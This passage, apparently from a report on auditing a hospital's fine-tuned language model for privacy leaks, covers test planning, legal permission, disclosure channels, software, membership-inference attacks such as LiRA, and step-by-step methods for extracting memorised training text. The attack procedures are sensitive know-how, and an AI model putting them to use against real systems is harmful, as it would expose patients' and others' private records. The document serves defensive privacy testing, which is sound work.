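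Canaries avoid many of these difficulties because the testers know exactly which artificial records went into training, and no patient is harmed if one comes out. The testers must plant them before training, so the hospital cannot add any to its existing model, but it could add them at the next fine-tuning, giving each one a made-up patient and a random code. Those patients should be obviously fictitious, in case a doctor sees one in a draft. Canaries also leave some doubt about whether real records can be extracted, since a model may memorise a random code more or less easily than an account of a rare disease. When there is time to plan, the hospital should test with both canaries and real records.

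### How many queries, and when to stop

The query budget should match the number of requests the attacker in the threat analysis could send. Ten test accounts can send one staff member's monthly total of 6,000 requests in three days. With 500 training letters and 500 held-out letters, that allows six attempts per letter.

Six attempts per letter can badly underestimate the danger to one person. If a single request produces the right text with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $q$ requests is

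$$1-(1-p)^q.$$

If each request has a probability $p = 1/1{,}000$ of reproducing the target letter, the chance that at least one of six requests succeeds is about 0.6%. The testers would expect to extract about three of the 500 training letters. A colleague who spent all 6,000 requests on one neighbour's letter would have a 99.8% chance of seeing the right text at least once. The real risk is lower, because they would still have to recognise it among thousands of wrong answers, but it is far above 0.6%. A leakage rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of queries per target. Testers with access to the model's weights can calculate $p$ directly for every letter.

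Network testers may have shown what they need to as soon as they get in, and NIST notes that a test can be designed to stop just before an action that would cause damage. Stopping a privacy test at the first success, however, would distort the measured leak rate. If only one of 500 letters leaks and it is the fortieth tried, testers who stop there will report a rate of 2.5% instead of 0.2%. The rules should therefore require testers to report the first leaked letter at once and then, unless there is an emergency, complete the planned number of queries. The number of letters needed depends on how precise the result has to be.

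Some events should still halt the test. NIST's template for rules of engagement (the document that sets out what testers may do) covers halting criteria and a procedure for resuming. Obvious criteria for the hospital are signs of a real intruder, a slowdown that affects doctors on the wards, and output from the live patient-record system, which would mean the leak comes from somewhere other than the model. NIST recommends stopping work on the affected systems until the organisation has dealt with the incident.

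### The order of the attacks

CNIL advises trying easy attacks first, which saves money because some attacks need a great deal of skill and computing power. If simple queries extract personal data, the developer may not need to run the more expensive attacks. Otherwise, the developer has to go on to test every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

After an attack succeeds, CNIL lets the developer either stop and assume the worst for all the training data, or go on to harder attacks. Stopping makes sense if the hospital has already decided to retrain the model, or would restrict access to it whatever the result. Continuing makes sense if the result would change a decision. For instance, the hospital might open the assistant to patients if only public web text leaks, but not if the discharge letters leak too.

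There is a practical problem with going strictly from easy to hard. The time may run out before the testers reach the attacks that would do the most damage. NIST wants penetration tests to cover both the most likely and the most damaging patterns of attack, including malicious administrators. Radack gives a further reason to begin with the least privileged position, which is that testers who start inside may learn things an outsider would not know. A reasonable compromise is to follow CNIL's order but reserve part of the budget for the attack on the weights. For the hospital, the plan might look like this:

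| Stage | Access | Work | Budget | End of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten ordinary staff accounts | Try to extract 500 training letters from details a colleague could know; repeat with 500 held-out letters | 6,000 requests over three days | All requests sent |
| 2 | Test server with probabilities | Membership inference on 1,000 training letters and 1,000 held-out letters | Each letter scored once | All letters scored |
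| 3 | Copy of the weights on an isolated machine | Calculate the extraction probability of chosen letters; generate text in bulk and search it for training letters | 518,400 generated letters, about one day on one graphics card | Budget used |

The hospital should reserve time for stage 3 even if stage 1 produces a leak. If the tests find only text from the base model's pre-training data, the hospital can use CNIL's choice to decide how much further to test.

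### Written permission

NIST recommends a written plan for every test, whoever carries it out. The plan covers the scope, the authorised testers, the logistics, the handling of sensitive data and what to do in an incident. It also lists the systems that testers must leave alone. For the hospital, these would include the live patient records, which the assistant reads when it drafts a letter. Rules of engagement can replace the plan or add to it, and they authorise actions the organisation's policies usually forbid. Signed approval also protects the testers, because someone who sends thousands of requests for patients' letters looks like an attacker. NIST advises involving lawyers whenever a test is intrusive.

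The hospital's signature may not be enough. NIST notes that if another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. The same applies to a model on a supplier's servers. The supplier's terms may forbid attempts to extract training data, and its monitoring system may close the account during the test, cutting off a service that wards depend on. A customer should get permission from the supplier that names the accounts, dates and types of attack. The hospital avoids this problem because it runs the model on its own server, but it should still read the base model's licence.

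Testing can also count as processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even when it is only meant to protect people, as CNIL notes for models that may have been trained on personal data. Each participant in CNIL's testing programme is responsible for its own processing, must use lawfully obtained models and data, and must document its legal basis. Participants must also work in a secure environment, restrict access, keep a record of operations and make no decisions about individuals based on the results.

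CNIL treats the tests in that programme as scientific research, so they are presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data was first used. A hospital that runs its own test outside the programme should not assume the same reasoning applies. It should involve its data protection officer and write down its own legal basis before the first query.

### Handling what comes out

When a test might expose personal data to unauthorised people, NIST suggests replacing the data with false data on a separate test system. That does not work for memorisation, because the test has to check whether the model memorised the real letters. Canaries are the nearest equivalent to false data. If the testers use real letters, they have to control the output instead.

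A prompt that contains the opening of a patient's letter is also personal data, and so is the log that records it. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the test sends that text to the supplier, so testers should use canaries wherever they can. The assistant's ordinary chat logs will contain the test queries too, so the clean-up has to cover them.

NIST recommends logging at least the time, the tester, the machine used, the target, the tool and the command. It also recommends encrypting sensitive results and limiting access to people who need them. At the end, testers should overwrite or destroy the storage, because recovery software can restore deleted files. Someone from the hospital should check that outside testers have done this. Erasing the results conflicts slightly with the need to test again after a repair, since NIST notes that a retest can confirm a fix only if it repeats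 the original test exactly. The hospital can keep the test code, the settings and a list of letter numbers, and erase the extracted text once it has recorded the counts. For a retest, it can rebuild the prompts from its own archive.

Finally, the plan should name the person who decides whether a successful extraction reveals a data breach. CNIL expects the provider to prevent further exploitation of the weakness and, where possible, to find out whether anyone has already exploited it. The provider has 72 hours to notify CNIL of a breach that is likely to put people at risk, which leaves little time to find a suitable lawyer. Notifying CNIL is not an admission of fault, and a provider that tested properly and documented its work may not be liable if an unforeseeable advance later makes extraction possible.

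### Testing without an invitation

Researchers whom the model's developer had not hired found some of the best-known leaks. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outside evaluators are more numerous, more varied in background and more independent than a company's own staff or contractors. They also have less protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

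Protection has grown since then, but it has gaps. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, published a standard statement that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of AI systems. The statement helps only where the organisation has adopted it. HackerOne's existing safe harbour excludes research done for extortion, and HackerOne advises researchers to ask first about anything borderline. It also suggests that a clear statement of authorisation may help distinguish good-faith research from a data breach under many privacy laws. But an organisation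 cannot waive the rights of the people whose details a researcher extracts, so a careful researcher collects only what is needed to demonstrate the leak.

Researchers then need somewhere to report what they find. OpenAI accepts reports of vulnerabilities and pays for some through a bug bounty programme. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that some of the channels existed. Developers said they needed the exact model, version, means of access and location, which most forms did not collect in a standard way.

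This matters for training data because a leak in one base model can affect every product built on it. *FLARE-AI* also introduces a form of the same name, built after consulting 49 experts, that sends one report to several developers and registries. The survey found a more serious gap for people testing image models, whose training data may include images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images can be a crime whatever the reason, but only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on reporting them. The rules of engagement should tell testers, before they generate any images, what to do about this risk.

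### Software for the tests

France is building a public library for this work, called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the project is needed because the research is scattered, published code needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard way to program the tests. PEReN, a French government centre of digital expertise, is writing most of the library. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, the IPoP research project provides the scientific direction, and CNIL steers the work and supplies the legal framework.

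The partners opened the testing phase with a workshop on 13 April 2026 and planned to publish the library in autumn. No public release had appeared by early December, near the end of the project's planned 18 months. In the application form, CNIL asks about what participants may have to supply, including access to the model's probabilities, loss and some gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the weights). It also asks whether they can provide shadow models, which are similar models trained on known data so that testers can learn how members and non-members differ.

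Several open-source libraries are available. PrivacyGuard, which Melis (2025) describes, has quick membership-inference tests and stronger ones that need shadow models, and it can test whether generative models reproduce training data. It is probably the closest match for the hospital's three stages. According to the OECD catalogue entry *Privacy Meter*, the library of that name reports the risk to the whole training set and to individual records, at several levels of access. Those reports can feed into a data protection impact assessment. SACRO-ML, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *SACRO-ML*, has tools for checking trained models for disclosure, including membership and attribute inference. OWASP's AI Testing Guide is broader and more useful for planning test cases than for calculating a leakage rate.

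Testers should check that a library is still maintained, because the failure of an old attack may be falsely reassuring. For example, spring-epfl's *mia*, an early tool for membership inference, has been read-only since January 2023, and its page directs users to newer projects. NIST advises evaluating any tool before use, in some cases by reading its code for anything malicious. The hospital can also run the chosen software on the base model before fine-tuning. That model was not trained on the letters, so if the software appears to identify training letters there, either the tool is faulty or the two groups of letters differ in some way unrelated to memorisation.

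## Testing whether a record was in the training data

A membership-inference test uses records that the testers already know were or were not in the training data. For each record, they calculate a score from the model's response and flag the record as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The hospital's testers run this test in the second stage of their plan, with 1,000 member letters and 1,000 non-member letters.

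### A threshold on the loss

The simplest score is the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the record was in the training data. The hospital's model has an average loss of 1.09 on its training letters and 1.21 on the held-out ones, so a threshold of 1.15 would probably be right slightly more than half the time.

Loss usually varies far more from letter to letter than training changes it for any one letter. A letter about a routine cataract operation is mostly stock phrases, so its loss is low whether or not the model trained on it. A letter about a rare disease may still have a high loss after training. A single loss threshold therefore mostly separates routine letters from unusual ones.

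In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) evaluated the loss test on an image classifier trained on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with another 25,000 kept as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the test could rule out membership for some photographs but could not establish it with any confidence.

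### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

It is better to check whether the loss is low for that particular record. To do this, testers need to know what loss to expect from a model that trained on the record and from one that did not. They find out by training shadow models, also called reference models, in the same way as the target model. Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea and used the shadow models' outputs to train a second model to recognise how a model responds to its own training data.

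Carlini and colleagues use shadow models differently in their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA. For a record $x$, the steps are:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with $x$ in the sample and half without.
2. Query every shadow model with $x$ and note its score.
3. Fit a bell curve (a normal distribution) to the scores from each half, which gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for models that trained on $x$ ("in") and for those that did not ("out").
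4. Query the target model with $x$, and compare how well its score $s$ fits the two curves:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

$\mathcal{N}(s \mid \mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height of the bell curve at $s$. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. If the two curves were exactly right, no other test with the same false-positive rate would identify more members, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For classifiers the score is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer, because raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1 and don't follow a bell curve.

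Suppose the target model's loss on a letter about a rare disease is 1.09. Shadow models that trained on this letter have an average loss of 1.10 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Those that didn't train on it average 1.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The likelihood ratio is about 14, which is fairly strong evidence of membership. For a cataract letter with the same loss, the average is 1.05 for shadow models that trained on it and 1.08 for those that didn't, and both standard deviations are 0.05. The ratio is 0.74, which is weak evidence against membership.

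The testers can use the same 64 shadow models to test every letter. If they train each model on a random half of the hospital's 42,000 letters, every letter will be in about 32 of the training sets and missing from the rest. They should keep each patient's letters together when splitting the data, because medical history copied between letters would otherwise put part of a "missing" letter back into the training set. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model 64 times is expensive but possible, whereas almost no one could afford to pre-train one 64 times.

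If an attacker learns of a new target record after training the shadow models, none of them will have trained on it. The offline version of LiRA therefore uses only the "out" curve. It calculates how often a model that had never trained on the record would do at least as well on it as the target model. For the rare-disease letter, 1.09 is 2.2 standard deviations below 1.20, and a model that had never trained on the letter would get a value that low about 1.4% of the time. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

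At that same rate, the full attack flagged 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, while the method of Shokri and colleagues flagged 0.3% and the loss threshold flagged none. The attack also worked when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's. It lost little when the attacker guessed the wrong model design, but data from a different source weakened it. An outsider with similar letters from another hospital could therefore try it. Using more than 64 shadow models added little.

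Some records were more exposed than others. Carlini and colleagues added photographs with wrong labels to the training set, and these were much easier to identify as training data than ordinary ones. The testers should therefore report results for the hospital's outlier records separately.

Researchers still measure new attacks against LiRA, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), though *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that raises the true-positive rate by over 25% when false positives are rare. A warning sign that takes less computation is the ratio of test loss to training loss, which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found to be closely related to LiRA's success. The hospital's model has a ratio of 1.11. The ratio can't replace the attack, though, because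 Carlini and colleagues found that the number of members the attack caught could differ a hundredfold between models with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue against using average accuracy to measure privacy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of a service's users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. The second attack is useless, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies.

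The same objection applies to the AUC, a popular summary metric that gives the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use because they wrongly flag half of the non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

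Suppose the hospital's testers run LiRA and flag 60 of the 1,000 members and 5 of the 1,000 non-members. The true-positive rate is 6% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, so members were 12 times as likely as non-members to be flagged. Although the test classified only 1,055 of the 2,000 letters (53%) correctly, 60 of the 65 letters it flagged (92%) were in the training set.

The 92% holds only because the testers made half of their sample members. An attacker has to start from whatever share of members there is among the people they are interested in. If that share is $\pi$, the chance that a flagged person is a member is

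$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Take an insurer that holds old letters about 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are in the training set. It would flag about 6 of those 100 and about 50 of the other 9,900. A flagged customer is then a member with a probability of about 11%. That is 11 times the starting figure of 1%, and still wrong eight or nine times out of ten. A colleague who already has good reason to think that a neighbour's letter was used, and puts the chance at 50%, would end up at 92%.

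Five false positives are also too few to estimate the second rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.2%, and the insurer's 11% could be between about 5% and 27%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% with 1,000 non-members would mean relying on a single letter. The testers should also choose the threshold on different letters from those they use to measure the rates, for instance by splitting the letters into five parts and measuring the rates on each part in turn, using a threshold chosen on the other four.

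*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrapper for existing attacks that guarantees a limit on the expected proportion of non-members among those flagged. Testers can also convert an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates into a lower bound on ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy. Some attacks need only a model's predicted labels, not its probabilities.

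### Matched non-members and blind baselines

A high score can come from a badly chosen set of non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, took eight sets of members and non-members that other researchers had used to evaluate attacks on large models. For each one they built a blind baseline, a method that sorts the records without ever querying the model. It should do no better than chance. On all eight sets it did better than the best published attack. Four of the eight show how this comes about:

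| Test set | How the two groups differed | False-positive rate | Members flagged, best published attack | Members flagged, blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 against pages from after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Books added to the site before or after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | Original English captions against machine-translated ones | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
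| arXiv papers | February 2023 against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for dates in the text flagged 52.3% of the members. The books were published in the same period, but the website had changed the format of its preface, for example by replacing the file ending ".htm" with ".html". The arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from the month before to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which came out that March.

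Removing duplicates can also introduce a difference between the training and held-out sets. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. If both copies land in the training set, the clean-up deletes one, but if both land in the held-out set, a clean-up that compares held-out text only with training text leaves both. The two sets then have different proportions of repeated text. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it at random avoids this.

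The hospital divided its letters itself, which helps, but it could still make mistakes of this kind. If it removed names only from the 40,000 training letters, a blind baseline could identify the non-members by their names. Once the testers have dropped the overlapping held-out letters, most of the remaining ones concern patients who came only once, so the testers should compare them with members that also concern one-time patients.

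Testers can check whether members and non-members differ in wording by training a simple classifier on the words of some of the letters and using it to tell members from non-members among the rest. If the two groups are comparable, its AUC should be close to 0.5, and at a false-positive rate of 0.5% it should flag about 0.5% of the members. If it flags 4%, most of the 6% flagged in the main test may have nothing to do with the model.

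Another kind of error remains even when the two groups match perfectly. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. For the hospital, such a non-member could be a second letter about the same patient. Flagging that letter is a false positive if the testers count letters, but it still correctly suggests that the patient is in the training data. The report should therefore state whether the testers counted letters or patients.

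### What the tests find in language models

Early evidence suggested that these attacks mostly work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The AUC was below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. The exception was code from GitHub, where it reached about 0.7.

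Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers pre-train on enormous datasets and usually go through them only about once, so each document leaves little trace. Members and non-members are also hard to separate because their text overlaps. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also occurred somewhere in the training data. The researchers also found a problem for leak testing. After they changed a tiny fraction of the words in a member, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member, although the model might still reveal its contents.

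None of the five attacks used a set of purpose-trained shadow models, so they may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 of them for each target. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models had been trained for one pass through the usual amount of data. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion, so larger models were not always easier to attack.

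Membership was easier to detect when models trained on the same data repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on half of the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the verdict on an individual text could flip when only the order of the training data changed.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts most exposed to membership inference were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A hospital that finds a membership leak therefore cannot assume that an attacker could extract its letters.

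*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published its training data and the exact order in which they were used. They reran an official training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing some passages with new documents. A coin toss decided which document to insert from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The published model had trained on the same data except for the replaced passages, so it served as a control.

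A single exposure in training raised the probability the model assigned to a document, and in 85% of the pairs the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. The effect was too small to be much use for testing individual documents. Even with this ideal comparison model, which no real attacker would have, the AUC was 0.767 and the test flagged 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the documents under suspicion were members, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be non-members. Tests without any comparison model performed close to chance.

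Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to identify, and Banaei and colleagues caught 52% of them when they set a separate threshold for each kind of text. Repetition mattered even more, raising the share of member scientific papers flagged at a 1% false-positive rate from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end, and later training to make the model a better assistant removed little of what was left.

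The hospital's model is probably much more exposed than these pre-trained ones, because fine-tuning uses far smaller datasets and often goes through them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models to be significantly more vulnerable. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, may reduce this exposure.

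How much fine-tuning increases a model's vulnerability to membership inference varies widely. In one comparison in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), attacks had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.72, and true-positive rates between 0.8% and 5.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), attacks on fine-tuned models had an average detection score of 0.95, compared with about 0.01 for a blind baseline. The number of training passes and the size of the dataset probably explain much of this gap. A hospital can't infer its own risk from a published figure and has to measure it.

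Using the original base model as the only comparison model saves money but is likely to weaken the test. Banaei and colleagues did the equivalent when they compared the finished model with the published version from before the training stage, and the AUC fell to 0.603. A second model trained on the same data in a different order gave an AUC of 0.745, almost as good as the ideal comparison model. So even one extra fine-tuning run on similar letters is likely to give a better comparison model than the base model.

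*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a badly matched comparison could distort any of these numbers. The researchers matched members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary until a blind baseline had an AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 attacks then reached an average AUC of 0.68. It was one of the simplest, which divides the loss by the size of the compressed text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

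### Can a test prove that a model trained on a given work?

An author who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on their book has a harder task than the hospital. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference can't give a court convincing evidence. The book's author would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when a developer did not use the book. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the book in its training data, and nobody outside the company can train that model.

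Testing other books that the model certainly never saw doesn't solve this. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on the book has a 50% chance of a very low loss on it, but always has a high loss on other unseen books. The author tests a thousand other books, gets no false positives and concludes that the false positive rate is close to zero, although it is 50% for this book. Books published after the model's training ended also differ from the author's book in date, as in WikiMIA.

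Authors could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts. In a hypothetical from Zhang and colleagues, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles. The comparison can't separate the effect of training on a book from the effect of training on web pages written about it after publication.

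The argument does not affect the hospital, which knows its training set and can train models without any given letter. It is also weaker for open models. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% error level, so having many works may help an author succeed. But the test required well-matched non-members and a very similar comparison model. The OLMo model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers it had never trained on, because it had trained on similar ones, and this shift was larger than the effect of membership itself. Adding more papers to the collection does not remove such a shift. The argument by Zhang and colleagues still holds for a commercial chatbot with secret training data.

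One of the three kinds of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is a canary, a random string that an author or publisher hides in a text before publication. They later check how highly the model ranks it among all the possible strings, as in *The Secret Sharer*. If there are $N$ possible strings and only the top $k$ count as proof, the chance of a false accusation is at most $k/N$. With a random nine-digit number and $k$ set to 1,000, it is one in a million. Publishers can also watermark a text by subtly favouring certain words, which leaves a detectable trace in a model even if only 5% of its training text carries the mark.

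Both methods need preparation, so they don't help with a book that has already been published. The only evidence left is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Failing to extract one is weak evidence that the book was not in the training data, because the 713 training records that Hayes and colleagues identified were practically impossible to extract.

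## Testing whether training text or images can be extracted

Testers can look for extractable text in two ways. They can give the model the opening of a known training text and see whether it continues with the rest, or they can generate large amounts of text and search it for any passages from the training data. The hospital needs both tests because a curious colleague would try to extract one patient's letter, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could generate letters in bulk and keep whatever looked genuine.

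### Continuing a known text

The standard test is to give the model 50 consecutive tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50, about 37 words, exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and the GPT-Neo figures in *Quantifying Memorization* come from a test of this kind. Testers normally use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always gets the same reply, so one attempt per passage is enough.

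It is better to test several passages from each discharge letter than only the opening, because the first 50 tokens may be a letterhead and a greeting, which give the model no information about the patient. A 500-token letter contains 41 passages of 100 tokens if a new passage starts every ten tokens.

This test assumes that the attacker already holds part of the letter. In the first stage of the hospital's plan, the testers use only what a colleague might know, such as the patient's age, ward and complaint, so they will probably extract less.

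### Allowing for repeated attempts

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, can miss text that a model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The model got the first 36 tokens of a continuation right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Most chatbots instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. With this method, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

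The chance $p$ of getting a 50-token text $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50} f_\theta(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The formula behind the query budget, $P = 1-(1-p)^n$, then gives the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts. If $p$ is 0.001, then 1,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen probability $P$:

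$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With the same $p$, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts. Even a $p$ of 0.001 over 50 tokens requires the model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.87 on average.

Testers who can read the model's probabilities can calculate $p$ without making thousands of attempts. They feed in the true text once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes no more computation than a single greedy test. The calculation must use the same settings as the deployed system, because many systems discard all but the most probable tokens (often the top 40) before choosing one, which changes $p$.

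Hayes and colleagues compared the two measures on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' continuations, while 9.04% were extractable with unlimited attempts. For the 12-billion model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models incorrectly by how much training data they leak. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but random sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

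However, the greedy figure can overstate the risk from someone with few attempts. If an extraction counts only when it has a 99.9% chance of success, the smaller Pythia model needed more than 169 attempts per email to match its greedy rate. The risk to a passage therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a passage in one of the hospital's letters has a $p$ of one in a million. A colleague who uses a month's 6,000 requests on it has a 0.6% chance of seeing it. A thief who generates 518,400 letters from the same opening in a day has a 40% chance.

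### Near-exact copies

An exact-match test would record no leak if a model reproduced a letter with one comma missing. Testers can allow for small differences by using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Under a common rule, a text counts as a match with up to five edits in 50 tokens.

Adding up the chances of all the near-copies is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Sampling is slow too, since a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, offer a cheaper method:

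1. Start from the opening and keep a list of the 20 most probable partial continuations.
2. At each step, extend every entry by its 40 most probable next tokens, then cut the list back to the best 20.
3. After the last token, keep all the complete continuations, up to 800, with their exact probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true text.

The total is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of producing it with up to five edits.

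The researchers also tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The share they extracted depended on both choices:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training ended, so allowing five edits produced few coincidental matches. Allowing edits matters more for some texts than for others. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when the researchers accepted near-copies, often because the spacing next to a dash differed.

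Edit distance treats all tokens alike, which is a weakness for medical text because changing a comma and changing a diagnosis both count as one edit. The hospital should record separately whether the model reproduced the patient's details correctly.

### Coincidences, leading prompts and public text

A match is evidence of memorisation only if the model would be unlikely to produce the same words without having trained on the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 2 32B gets Wikipedia passages right by chance, using 5,000 passages from articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. Given a 50-token opening, the model produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could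 have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rate for training passages was 0.74%. The model completed only one of the new passages, and that text turned out to have been in the training data.

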